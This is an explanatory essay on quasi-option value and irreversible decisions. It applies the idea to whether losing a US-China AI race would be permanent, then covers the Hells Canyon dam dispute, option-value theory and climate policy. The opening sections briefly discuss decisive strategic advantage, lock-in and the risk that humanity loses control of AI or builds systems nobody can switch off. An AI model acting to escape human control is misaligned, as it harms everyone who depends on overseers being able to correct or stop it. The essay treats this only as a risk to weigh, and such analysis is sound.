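# Irreversibility, quasi-option value and the permanence of losing an AI race

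## What losing an AI race would mean, and why permanence matters

An AI race is a competition between states, or blocs of states, to build the most capable artificial intelligence first. In 2026 the main competitors are the United States and China. Politicians talk about the prize as artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all or nearly all the work people can do, or the superintelligence that might follow it, which would far exceed human abilities. Each side can race for dominance or accept a shared position in which both have powerful AI and neither commands the other. Racing offers a larger prize but risks defeat and leaves less time to make the technology safe. Whether racing is sensible depends a good deal on how bad a defeat would be and how long it would last. In the 1970s, economists thinking about dams and wilderness worked out how to reason about irreversible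 decisions, and their reasoning is relevant to this choice too.

The US and Chinese governments are currently both competing and cooperating on AI. On November 10, 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a new dialogue with China on superintelligence, in which the two sides expect to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. He also described a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. President Trump had agreed to the alert system in September, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), but said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent later added that Trump and President Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI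 decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent mentioned no limit on how capable a system either country may build.

### Three ways to lose

People who argue about the AI race often mean different things by losing. The mildest loss is coming second in a market. A country's firms sell fewer models and its businesses buy better ones from abroad, but it keeps its government, its armed forces and the chance to try again. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) argues that power lies in the ability to use AI across factories, ports, hospitals and power grids, and suggests that China may already be years ahead there. If so, the United States could be losing in this sense now, despite having the world's strongest models, and could recover through ordinary investment and policy.

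A worse defeat is temporary subordination, in which the rival sets the terms of trade and security for a generation or two before the balance returns. Brookings' *Whoever leads in artificial intelligence in 2030 will rule the world* (2020) argued that the leader in 2030 would dominate until 2100, because countries cannot leapfrog a general purpose technology such as steam or electricity and must catch up before they can overtake. That rules out a short cut, but it does not explain why catching up should take seventy years. The same commentary estimated that the delay between invention and widespread use had shrunk from about 80 years for the steam engine to about 20 for information technology, and shorter delays might help a follower as much as a leader.

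Losing could also mean permanent subordination if the winner gained what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. Today there is no authority above states. A state with such an advantage could replace that arrangement with a hierarchy, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, and the losers might have no means of ever regaining their former position. Writers on the far future use the term "lock-in" for the point after which an important feature of the world is very unlikely to change for a very long time.

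### Who thinks defeat would be permanent

The case for permanence rests mostly on the idea that whoever reaches AGI first will have it improve itself, at the speed of machines instead of human programmers, and pull further ahead. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a technology executive who rejects this idea, described it as a common belief in Washington. Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, gave a careful version in January 2025 while arguing for keeping advanced chips from China. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* quotes him as saying that the United States and its allies might for a time be alone in having the most powerful models. He said it was unclear whether this would last, but thought it possible that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into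 a durable advantage".

Officials have been less careful. In June 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent ranked a Chinese lead above every other AI danger to the United States (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). On September 8 he went further and said that if China won, "nothing else would matter", a remark that *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026) linked to fears in Washington that Beijing was catching up. According to CNN Chile's *Estados Unidos*, he argued that a Chinese lead would make America's strategic strengths irrelevant and that even its military spending would no longer protect it. Trump wrote that month, in capitals, that whoever wins AI wins. In March, Senator Jim Banks had predicted that a victorious China would "seize the moment and dominate us" (Senator Jim Banks's office, 2026, *Sen. Banks on AI*).

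The same alarm exists in China. Huang Ping, a public policy scholar at the Chinese University of Hong Kong in Shenzhen, wrote in July 2026 of an existential "knockout game" with the United States. According to *Why AI race with US is a 'knockout game'* (Zhou, 2026), he feared for China's technological sovereignty and national security, and wanted strong state backing for open-source AI to counter American firms' costly closed models.

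Hardly any of these statements includes a duration, so domination could mean seventy years or forever. Bessent's warning was also conditional on China "pulling away", which is a stronger event than China finishing first. Anthropic's scenarios for 2028 are similarly imprecise. Anthropic holds that democracies must lead and should avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up, which makes sense only if a follower can catch up.

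### Who thinks it would not

Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has been the most prominent doubter that the AI race has an end. In April 2025 he called it "a long-term, infinite race", a remark that Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"* (2025) recalled that November, when he was predicting a Chinese win. Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026) reported in July 2026 that he rejected the notion of a race with an endpoint because both countries would be around for a long time. He has an obvious interest here, having described China as a $50 billion market for his company. But some China hawks have used nearly the same words. *U.S. In 'Indefinite' AI Race With China, Congressmen Say* (2026), an article reposted by Senator Jim Banks's office, covers two congressmen who spoke in June of an "indefinite race", one of them Brian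 Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee. A country can fall behind in an indefinite race without losing permanently.

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that AI software spreads too fast for anyone to hold a lead. By the figures he cites, performance gaps between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. This is good evidence about the chatbots of 2024 and early 2025, but much weaker evidence about an AI that improves itself, which is the case that worries the other camp. For that case, the doubters point to theft and weapons. Rendall and colleagues cite, among others, an August 2026 interview with the AI policy researcher Helen Toner for the view that espionage could make any advantage short-lived. The political scientist James Fearon doubts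 that even a superintelligence could easily overcome a nuclear power's countermeasures, and a country that can still retaliate is hard to subordinate.

The loser might also resist. Victor Gao, vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalisation, a think tank, said in September 2026 that China "will never allow" any country to achieve AI dominance, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026). Rendall and colleagues note that states fearing a rival's decisive advantage have started preventive wars in the past. They think it hard to imagine a state attacking a nuclear-armed rival over an apparently harmless research programme. But they can imagine a government accepting some risk of nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it saw the other side's AI improving explosively. Such resistance might prevent a permanent defeat, but it could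 do more harm than the defeat would have.

### Four ideas for weighing a defeat

Expected utility is the standard way to score a gamble. It assigns each outcome a number for how good it is, multiplies that number by the outcome's probability, and adds up the results. Suppose a commuter can take a fast route, which takes 20 minutes on nine days out of ten and 80 minutes on the tenth, or a slow route that always takes 30. The fast route averages 26 minutes, so it is the better choice on an ordinary day. But if the commuter has a job interview in 40 minutes and only arriving on time counts, being on time scores 1 and being late scores 0. The fast route then scores 0.9 and the slow one 1, so the slow route is better, even though the probabilities haven't changed. Someone who says that nothing else would matter after a Chinese victory is scoring the AI race in the same way, by counting only whether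 China wins.

Concave utility means valuing each further unit of something less than the one before. Somebody who has just won a million dollars will usually refuse to toss a coin for two million or nothing, although the average is the same, because the second million would improve their life less than the first. If satisfaction follows the square root of the money, the sure million scores 1,000 and the coin toss about 707, and the winner should refuse any toss with less than a 71 percent chance of success. A state that values power this way has a strong reason to take a guaranteed share. That reason no longer applies if the state believes half the power would bring it no security, and much of the rhetoric about winning relies on this belief without arguing for it.

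Discounting means counting later gains and losses for less than present ones. If a flat is worth the same amount to live in every year, then at a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a thirty-year lease is worth about 59 percent as much as owning the flat for ever. At 1 percent, it is worth about 26 percent as much. Permanent subordination is therefore moderately worse than thirty years of it for a government that discounts at 3 percent, and far worse for one that discounts at 1 percent.

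The last idea is the difference between a reversible and an irreversible choice. If a homeowner fells an oak to get more light, it will grow back in a century or so, which is too late for the homeowner. A step is irreversible in practice if people cannot undo it, or if undoing it would take enough money, effort or time to matter to the decision. By that standard, a thirty-year subordination is irreversible for the people who live through it, and a policy of speed may be too, if it ends with a system that nobody can switch off. When a step is irreversible and new information is still arriving, waiting has an extra value that standard calculations leave out, because the decision-maker can use that information. Economists call this quasi-option value. For example, a homeowner who waits a month for a tree surgeon's report can use it to decide whether to fell the oak.

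### One premise, two conclusions

On the day that Bessent said nothing else would matter, a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment research (work on making AI pursue the goals its makers intend), publicly agreed and put the chance of such an outcome above 10 percent within ten years. Senator Bernie Sanders had called for an immediate pause in AI development the week before. ChinaTechNews.com's *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) reports all of these events. Bessent's call to go faster and Sanders's call to stop both came from fear of an outcome that nobody could reverse.

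Economists usually advise avoiding an irreversible step while there is still something to learn. Abiri uses this reasoning against racing when he describes the countries involved as competing to "push a button we cannot un-push". But a government that fears permanent defeat can use the same reasoning to conclude that falling behind is the irreversible step to avoid.

An invented example shows how the decision to race can depend on whether defeat is permanent. Suppose racing cuts a country's chance of defeat from 30 percent to 20 and raises the chance that humanity loses control of AI from 5 percent to 10. Suppose also that a permanent loss of control scores minus 100 and that winning brings no extra benefit. If defeat is permanent and just as bad, racing gains 10 points and loses 5, so the country should race. If the country would recover from defeat after some decades, and scores it at minus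 40, racing gains 4 points and loses 5, so the country should hold back, even though the probabilities are the same. Someone who thinks extinction is much worse than subjection would hold back even to avoid a smaller risk of losing control, while someone who thinks racing adds little danger would hold back only if defeat were milder still, or never.

Abiri replies to those who favor racing that the two losses differ in kind, because the lead they gain will disappear within months and the safety they give up will not come back. If he is right about the lead, the puzzle is mostly resolved. If an AI lead can compound, the puzzle remains, and Rendall and colleagues add that racing would then be a gamble the United States might lose. Much therefore depends on how long the loser stays behind and whether waiting is itself irreversible. Economists developed the theory from a plan to dam a river canyon,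 where waiting was safe because the builders could always come back later.

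## A dam in Hells Canyon and the value of waiting for information

Hells Canyon is the deepest gorge in North America, averaging about a mile from rim to river. The Snake River runs through it between Idaho to the east and Oregon and Washington to the west. Its steep, narrow walls and heavy flow made it an excellent site for hydroelectric dams, but salmon and steelhead trout passed through it to reach their spawning grounds. Power companies, government agencies and conservationists fought over the canyon for two decades. Anthony Fisher, one of the economists who worked on the dispute, later wrote one of the two papers that founded the theory of quasi-option value.

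### The dispute

In 1955 the Federal Power Commission, which licensed non-federal dams, allowed the Idaho Power Company to build three dams in the canyon. The Northwest Power and Conservation Council, a regional planning body, describes the company's attempts to get fish past them. The company started building the first dam, Brownlee, in 1956, the same year the Commission approved $250,000 for studies of the problem. In 1958 it hung a plastic net across the reservoir to steer young fish towards collection points, so that trucks could carry them downstream. Parts of the net failed, and many fish went under or through it and into the turbines. Much deeper turbine intakes might have kept the fish out, but they would have required a more expensive concrete dam, and the company had already built a rock-fill one. The Commission ordered the company to abandon the net in 1963. According to the Council,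 the company built the dams too quickly for research that might have shown what would work.

The next fight was over a much larger dam downstream. In 1958 a consortium of four private utilities applied to build High Mountain Sheep, 670 feet tall with a reservoir 58 miles long. The Washington Public Power Supply System, an agency of public utilities, wanted to build a rival dam nearby. In November 1960 the Interior Department asked the Commission to put off both. It argued that power from a planned treaty with Canada would cover the region's needs for some years, and that biologists and engineers could use the time to find out whether salmon could get past such dams. The department was already arguing for the value of waiting for information, although nobody had yet expressed that value mathematically.

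The Commission licensed High Mountain Sheep anyway, in 1964, and the Interior Department challenged the license in court. In *Udall v. Federal Power Commission* (1967), the U.S. Supreme Court sent the case back to the Commission. Justice William O. Douglas wrote that the Commission had to decide whether the project was in the public interest, including whether anyone should build a dam there at all.

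### What the canyon was worth

To answer that question, the Commission needed some idea of what the canyon was worth without a dam. Economists had mostly avoided the subject. Fisher, Krutilla and Cicchetti (1972) complained in *The Economics of Environmental Preservation* that studies of river projects mentioned the loss of natural scenery only in passing, as an "extra-economic" matter. One of their examples was a book that John Krutilla had co-written. Krutilla, an economist at the research institute Resources for the Future, testified in the Commission's hearings on the canyon.

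Krutilla and Cicchetti (1972), in *Evaluating Benefits of Environmental Resources with Special Application to the Hells Canyon*, started from the usual method, which valued the dam at $2.9 million a year. They valued the undammed canyon at $895,000 for the first year by multiplying the estimated number of days people would spend fishing and hunting there by $5 to $25 a day. On those figures, the dam was worth more than three times as much as the canyon.

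The usual method assumed that the yearly benefits of the dam and the canyon would stay constant, but the two economists expected both to change. A hydroelectric dam's benefit is the money it saves compared with the next cheapest source of power. That saving would shrink, because power from thermal plants had been getting cheaper by about 4.5 percent a year. Allowing for this cut the dam's gross benefits by only 5 to 10 percent, but it halved the net benefits, because the two kinds of power cost nearly the same to begin with. At a discount rate of 9 percent, the dam was then worth $13.8 million in total. The canyon's benefits would grow, because more and richer people wanted wilderness and nobody could make more of it. With that growth included, the canyon needed to yield only $80,122 in its first year to match the dam. Its estimated yield was $895,000, about eleven times as much.

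These numbers were rough. The value of a day's fishing was a guess based on what people paid for private fishing rights, and the result depended heavily on growth. If the canyon had yielded a constant $895,000 a year forever, it would have been worth about $10 million, less than the dam. But growth of roughly 2.5 percent a year would have closed the gap, and Krutilla and Cicchetti expected visits alone to grow by 10 percent a year at first. So their conclusion would have held despite large errors in their assumptions.

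Their method did not account for learning, though. Fisher and colleagues showed that if a dam's benefits are falling relative to the canyon's, the best plan is to build it immediately or never. This holds if the forecasts are correct. They added that people could revise a decision not to build if something unexpected happened, such as energy costs starting to rise, but they did not estimate the value of this flexibility. Krutilla and Cicchetti listed option value among the losses they had not evaluated.

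Energy costs rose with the oil shock of 1973, but Congress still protected the canyon. Its *Public Law 94-199* (1975) created the Hells Canyon National Recreation Area and barred the Commission from licensing any new dam inside it. This decision left the option of a dam open, because a later Congress could repeal the law. Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, drew the same contrast for the geysers of Yellowstone. A country that protects them can later use the underground heat to make electricity, but it cannot get the geysers back once it has used up the heat.

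### What Arrow, Fisher and Henry proved

In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published a paper about a planner who has to decide on an irreversible project without knowing its future benefits, when some of the uncertainty will clear up later. The economist Claude Henry published a paper on the same problem that year. The common practice was to replace each uncertain benefit with its average and treat the average as certain. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, wrote that generations of analysts had done this, himself included.

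The two papers proved that this practice favors the irreversible step. A planner who expects to learn something useful should be more reluctant to develop now than one who expects to learn nothing. This holds even for a planner who is not risk-averse and cares only about the average result, because waiting might allow a better decision later, which raises that average.

Michael Hanemann, an economist at Berkeley, later put the argument into simpler notation. A planner can develop a piece of land in the first of two periods, in the second, or never. d₁ is 1 if the planner develops in the first period and 0 if not, and d₂ is the same for the second period. Development is irreversible, so land developed in the first period stays developed in the second. The planner knows the first-period benefits, B₁(d₁). The second-period benefits are B₂(d₁ + d₂, θ), where θ stands for whatever the planner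 does not know yet, such as the value of the canyon. E means the average over all possible values of θ, weighted by their probabilities, and "max" means the larger of two amounts.

If the planner develops now, there is nothing left to decide, and the total is the same whether or not they learn anything:

V∗(1) = V̂(1) = B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)]

If the planner waits but learns nothing, they have to choose in the second period by comparing averages:

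V∗(0) = B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}

If the planner waits and learns the true value of θ, they can choose whichever option has turned out to be better:

V̂(0) = B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}]

Quasi-option value is the value of waiting with learning minus the value of waiting without it, V̂(0) − V∗(0). In this model it cannot be negative, because a planner who learns θ can always keep to their original plan, which yields V∗(0) on average, and will change it only when the news shows that something else is better. This is an instance of Jensen's inequality. Quasi-option value is zero if no possible news would change the planner's choice.

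### An illustrative example

Suppose a dam would yield $10 million in the first period and $30 million in the second. If the planner leaves the canyon alone, it yields nothing in the first period. In the second, there is a one-in-four chance that it will prove to be worth $100 million; otherwise it will be worth nothing. These numbers are invented for illustration.

Building now gives 10 + 30 = 40. If the planner waits and learns nothing, the canyon is worth 25 on average in the second period and a dam is worth 30, so the planner builds the dam then and gets 30. Building now is therefore better than waiting without learning.

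Now suppose researchers will find out the canyon's worth before the second period. One time in four, the planner learns it is worth 100 and preserves the canyon. Three times in four, the planner learns it is worth nothing and builds the dam, which is worth 30. The expected value of waiting is 25 + 22.5 = 47.5, so waiting is better than building now. The quasi-option value is 47.5 − 30 = 17.5.

Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, describe quasi-option value as a tax that would correct a planner who ignores the chance to learn by waiting. Such a planner compares 40 for building now with 30 for waiting, and builds. With a tax of 17.5 on building early, the planner would compare 22.5 with 30 and correctly wait.

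A positive quasi-option value does not always make waiting the better choice. If the dam yielded 20 in the first period instead of 10, building now would give 50, more than waiting would, although the quasi-option value would still be 17.5. The economist A. Myrick Freeman had argued that quasi-option value could be negative. Fisher and Hanemann replied that he had confused it with the net benefit of preserving the land, which can be negative. They quoted Arrow and Fisher's view that irreversibility lowers the benefits of a project, which are then "balanced against costs in the usual way".

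The size of the effect depends on the case. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, tried to measure it for a wild relative of corn found in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. Ordinary corn needs replanting every year, but this plant is perennial, and breeders hoped to cross the two. In the partly hypothetical calculation, preserving the plant's habitat had a one in four chance of bringing any benefit. The expected future benefit of preservation was $0.763 billion, against $3.111 billion for developing the land. The quasi-option value was $0.328 billion, so development was worthwhile only if it brought at least that much more than preservation in the first period. This correction was about a tenth of the expected benefit from development, which is enough to settle a close decision but not to stop a clearly worthwhile project.

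### Two other kinds of option value

Burton Weisbrod wrote about option value in 1964, ten years before Arrow and Fisher, and his idea is easy to confuse with theirs. He meant the value of keeping a place available for people who might want to use it one day. Later economists defined this as a kind of insurance premium. Suppose someone has an even chance of wanting to visit a park and would value the visit at $40. The average benefit is $20. If the person is risk-averse and would pay $23 today to make sure the park will be there, the extra $3 is option value in this sense.

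A person indifferent to risk would not pay the extra $3, and nobody in the example learns anything before deciding. Fisher and Krutilla note that Weisbrod's kind of option value can also be negative, because preservation has its own risks, such as floods or power cuts that a dam would have prevented. Quasi-option value does not depend on attitudes to risk, and it exists only when someone can learn and then act on what they learn.

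The other related concept, real option value, comes from business investment. In 1994 the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck published a book about firms deciding whether to sink money into a project, such as a factory, without knowing what price its products will sell for. A firm that can invest later holds something like a call option, the right to buy a share at a fixed price. Real option value is the most the firm can expect to gain if it is free to invest now or later, minus the most it can expect to gain if it must invest now or never.

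In the canyon example, the best choice for a planner who can wait and learn is worth 47.5. A planner who had to choose now or never would build, because building is worth 40 and never building is worth 25 on average. The real option value is therefore 47.5 − 40 = 7.5, well below the quasi-option value of 17.5.

Fisher had argued that the two values were the same. He subtracted the value of the best choice without learning from the value of the best choice with it, and cancelled the common terms. That works only if waiting is the best choice in both cases. In the canyon example, the best choice without learning is to build now, and Fisher's formulas give 7.5.

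Paul Mensink and Till Requate pointed out in 2005 that the two values differ. They added a term, the pure postponement value, for the gain or loss from building later instead of now when nobody learns anything. In the example it is negative, because a planner who waits without learning loses the first 10. Traeger's *What's the Option?* (2013) explains and extends their correction. It uses a related quantity, the simple option value, which is what a planner gains from being able to build later, without learning, compared with never building.

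| Measure | What it compares | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-option value | Waiting with learning and waiting without it | 47.5 − 30 = 17.5 |
| Pure postponement value | Waiting without learning and building now | 30 − 40 = −10 |
| Real option value | The best choice with learning and the best now-or-never choice | 47.5 − 40 = 7.5 |
| Simple option value | Waiting without learning and never building | 30 − 25 = 5 |

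In Mensink and Requate's equation, quasi-option value plus pure postponement value equals real option value, which here gives 17.5 − 10 = 7.5. Fisher was right that both option values depend on learning and on being free to wait. But quasi-option value measures what the information is worth to a planner who waits, while real option value measures how much better off the planner is for being able to wait.

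Traeger shows that both measures lead to the same decision if the planner uses them correctly. A planner using real option value should wait whenever it is above zero. A planner using quasi-option value should build only if the project's net present value, which is the value of building now compared with never building, exceeds the sum of the quasi-option value and the simple option value. In the example, the net present value of 15 is less than the sum of 22.5, so the planner should wait. Comparing the 15 with the quasi-option value alone would give the right answer here, but could give the wrong one in another case.

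Traeger also shows that impatience can make it better to invest now. In one of his examples, a project costs 1 and pays either 4 or nothing, with equal chances. Investing now gains 1 on average. Waiting lets the investor avoid the bad outcome, which raises the average gain to 1.5 but delays it by a period. Waiting is better only if the investor values a gain in the next period at more than two-thirds of the same gain today.

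### When the argument applies

The argument for waiting requires uncertainty, irreversibility and learning. The planner should build immediately if the canyon were certain to be worth 25, because there would be nothing to find out, or if its value were uncertain but nobody would learn it in time.

Suppose the research might fail, leaving the planner no wiser in the second period. Waiting is then worth 30 plus 17.5 times the probability that the research succeeds. Waiting is better than building now only if that probability is above about 57 percent. Someone who wants to delay an irreversible step therefore needs to say what they expect to learn and how likely they are to learn it in time.

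Irreversibility can also be a matter of degree. Suppose engineers could remove the dam and restore the canyon if it turned out to be worth 100. The planner could then build now, collect the first 10, and pay for restoration one time in four. If restoration cost less than 40, this would be better than waiting. If it cost more than 70, the planner would never restore the canyon, because its value minus the cost of restoration would be less than the 30 from keeping the dam. Between 40 and 70, the dam is reversible in principle, but the planner should still wait.

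A real canyon would probably be expensive to restore. Fisher and Krutilla point out that sediment builds up behind a dam and that waterlogged banks can slide into the reservoir when the water level falls, as happened at Brownlee. If engineers removed the dam, the ground would be different, and so would the plants and animals living on it. Even a good restoration might not satisfy everyone, just as a collector who pays for a master's painting does not want an excellent copy.

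The model also assumes that learning does not depend on development, which Fisher and Hanemann call independent learning. For example, researchers can study the medicinal uses of a forest's plants without cutting the forest down. Under dependent learning, only development produces the information. An oil company may have to drill exploratory wells off the coast of California to find out whether there is enough oil to sell. Freeman, and separately Miller and Lad, showed that the case for waiting can fail under dependent learning, and Fisher and Hanemann agreed. If nobody learns anything by waiting, the case for doing some development becomes stronger.

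A planner can sometimes get the information by developing only part of a project. In the canyon example, suppose developing a tenth of the canyon would reveal what the rest was worth. That tenth would yield 4 over the two periods, and the remaining nine-tenths would be worth nine-tenths of 47.5, or 42.75. The total, 46.75, is more than the 40 from developing everything now or the 30 from waiting and learning nothing. The planner should therefore take the smallest step that provides the information. Whether a small step can do this depends on the project, since building half a dam, for example, would reveal little about a whole one.

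Small trials can also mislead if the harm takes time to appear. Fisher and Krutilla give the example of the chlorofluorocarbons in refrigerators, which damage the ozone layer. Most of the gas escapes only after people scrap the refrigerator, and the resulting skin cancers appear even later. By the time a trial shows the damage, much more may be on its way.

The proof also covers only the choice between developing all of the land and developing none of it. Hanemann showed that if the planner can develop any fraction of the land, the prospect of learning does not always reduce the best amount to develop now. It does under some further assumptions, such as that the land divides into separate plots whose benefits do not affect each other. Fisher and Krutilla thought this independence was the least plausible of those assumptions.

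Hells Canyon was an unusually easy case for waiting. Leaving the river alone did no lasting harm, whereas delaying climate policy has irreversible effects. Two groups of utilities wanted the same stretch of river, but neither could build without a licence, so the government could wait without either of them building first.

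## Climate policy, where acting and waiting are both irreversible

Economists have disagreed about whether the prospect of learning more about climate change is a reason to cut emissions harder now. The problem looks at first like Hells Canyon on a larger scale, because carbon dioxide stays in the air for a century or more, nobody knows exactly how much harm it will do, and research keeps reducing the uncertainty. By Arrow and Fisher's reasoning, governments that expect to learn more should cut emissions harder in the meantime. Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, reported that a number of economists had argued this, but thought the argument was mistaken.

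A government that leaves the canyon alone can still build the dam later, but money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered. If a power company replaces its coal plants with gas and warming turns out to be mild, it has wasted the investment. *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) describes how a government might therefore be pulled in two directions. It might emit less than it otherwise would, to avoid lasting damage, or invest less in pollution control, to avoid sinking money into equipment it turns out not to need. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) quotes a 1995 passage in which the UN's climate panel weighed the same two risks. Cutting too fast could mean scrapping power plants early for nothing, while delay could mean scrapping even more of them later in a hurry.

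An invented example shows how this can reverse the canyon result. Suppose a government can build clean power plants for 20 now, or wait ten years until scientists know how bad warming will be. There is a one-in-four chance that warming will be severe, in which case it will do 100 of damage unless the country has the plants. If warming is not severe, it will do no harm. If the government waits and then builds, the plants still cost 20, but the carbon emitted in the meantime does 20 of damage if warming is severe.

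If scientists are going to learn nothing, the government should build now for 20, because never building, or building later, costs 25 on average. If scientists will learn the truth, the government should wait, because waiting costs 40 one time in four and nothing otherwise, an average of 10. The prospect of learning was a reason not to build in the canyon, but here it is a reason to delay protecting the climate, because the plants are the investment that nobody can undo. If the government could sell them back at full price on learning that warming was mild, building now would cost only 5 on average, and it should build immediately.

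### Epstein's condition

The canyon proof compared developing everything with developing nothing. Emissions can take any value in between, and a different theorem covers that case. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, considered someone who chooses an amount x now, receives some news, makes a second choice, and only then finds out the truth. Write J(x, p) for the value of the best second choice, where p stands for the probabilities the person believes after hearing the news. The slope of J with respect to x is how much a little more x today would be worth later. Epstein proved that the effect of better news depends on how this slope varies with p:

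- If the slope is a convex function of p (one that curves upwards), the person should choose at least as much x now as they would with worse news.
- If it is concave (curves downwards), they should choose no more x than they would with worse news.
- If it is neither, the answer can go either way, depending on the risk and on the news.

This again follows from Jensen's inequality. More informative news spreads out the beliefs people may end up with, towards certainty one way or the other, without changing the average belief. The value of a little more x is a convex function of those beliefs, so spreading them out raises its average.

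One of Epstein's examples is a planner who can pave farmland for highways but cannot turn highways back into farms. An extra acre of farmland will be useful later if the planner turns out to have paved too much. If not, the planner can pave it then, so keeping it does no harm. The value of keeping the acre therefore never falls below zero, which makes it convex in the planner's beliefs. A planner who expects better information should pave less, as the canyon argument suggests.

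Another example goes against that argument, because expecting to learn something useful can make a person save less even though the money they spend is gone for good. The person divides their wealth among three periods. Epstein gave them the utility function c^(1−a)/(1−a), where c is spending and a is relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as spending rises. Expecting more informative news makes them save more in the first period if a is below 1 and less if a is above 1. If a is exactly 1, utility is the logarithm of spending, and the news doesn't change how much they save.

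For instance, suppose they have $100. Savings earn nothing between the first and second periods, but between the second and third, an investment is equally likely to multiply the money by nine or divide it by nine. "Learning" means finding out which will happen before deciding how much to invest.

| Relative risk aversion | Saved in the first period without learning | Saved in the first period with learning |
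|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $79 | $82 |
| 1 | $67 | $67 |
| 2 | $76 | $75 |

Learning lets the saver use the money better, which is a reason to save more. But it also means they can expect to be better off later, which is a reason to spend more today. Relative risk aversion determines which reason is stronger.

Gollier and colleagues found the same threshold in a model closer to climate change. People consume something that may prove harmful, the harm depends on total consumption over time, and researchers later improve their estimate of the harm. The result depends on absolute risk aversion, A, and prudence, P, which measures how much someone saves against future risk. For the utility function above, A is a/c and P is (a + 1)/c. The prospect of learning more is a reason to consume less today only if P is more than twice A, which here means that a is less than 1.

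The effect can be large. In one of their simulations, with a at 0.5, people consumed 10 units in the first period if they expected no information, but only 4 if they expected a signal that would move the odds of serious harm from 50–50 to either 70–30 or 30–70. With a at 2, and no limit on how fast people could undo the accumulation, expecting the same kind of signal made them consume more. Economists' estimates of a run from 0.1 to 100, so a government cannot tell from the theory alone whether to cut emissions sooner.

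### What the climate models found

In Kolstad's model, governments can regret both emitting too much and investing too much in pollution control. Gollier and colleagues explain that he represented sunk investment by not letting a country reverse its emissions cuts in the next period. This constraint makes it better to cut less at the start, as in the power plant example.

Kolstad then estimated these effects in *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* (1996), using a model of economic growth and climate in which the damage from warming is uncertain. He found that the build-up of gas had no significant effect of this kind on the best policy, and that the sunk cost of controls had a small one. He also found that a temporary carbon tax might be better than a permanent one, because it could leave the economy more flexible.

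The Ulphs showed that even the simplest model of global warming satisfies neither of Epstein's conditions, so his theorem does not determine whether learning calls for more abatement (cuts in emissions) or less. They derived another condition under which it calls for more. In a working paper of the same title, they also added uncertainty, learning and irreversibility to a model with realistic numbers by the economist David Maddison. For most of the values they tried, a government that expected to learn about the damage should cut emissions less today than one that did not. Times Higher Education called the findings controversial and reported the Ulphs' claim that it might even be beneficial to increase emissions.

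Saphores and Carr point out in *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect* that the Ulphs left investment irreversibility out of their model, so sunk power plants do not explain this result. A better explanation is that the irreversibility of emissions seldom mattered in models of this kind, which represented it as a rule that emissions cannot fall below zero. A government that has emitted too much can still make up for it by emitting less later, so it loses an option only if it would want to remove more carbon from the air than it emits. Gollier and colleagues thought this unlikely.

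They also suggested why several other well-known models, including one by William Nordhaus, found that learning hardly mattered. Those models used logarithmic utility, the one case where the saving and spending effects cancel out. Other economists had used these results to support modest cuts in emissions, so an assumption chosen for convenience may have influenced policy.

Some of the theory's founders thought the critics had gone too far. In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) argued that the conditions in this literature are sufficient but not necessary, so learning can still favor the flexible choice when those conditions don't hold. They thought the real exceptions were special cases that probably matter little in practice. But one exception is relevant to climate. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the canyon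 result fails when people are very reluctant to shift consumption from one period to another. With Epstein's utility function, this means a high value of a, which some economists consider realistic.

### Thresholds and catastrophes

The models that favored waiting mostly assumed that damage would build up smoothly and that governments could respond to bad news in time. These assumptions may not hold for an ice sheet that keeps collapsing after emissions have fallen. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, had already worked out the theory for polluted lakes. If sewage feeds too much algae, the trout may die out, be replaced by another species, and not return even when the water is clean again. Failing to act is irreversible once pollution passes a critical point. A government that cleans up and later finds that it was far from that point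 can go back to polluting, though it will have spent the money on the treatment plant.

The same change reverses the answer in the power plant example. Suppose ten more years of emissions would cross a threshold, so that severe warming would cause the full 100 of damage whether or not the government then built the plants. Waiting would cost 25 on average even if scientists learned whether warming will be severe, because they would learn it too late to prevent the damage. Building now costs 20, so the government should build.

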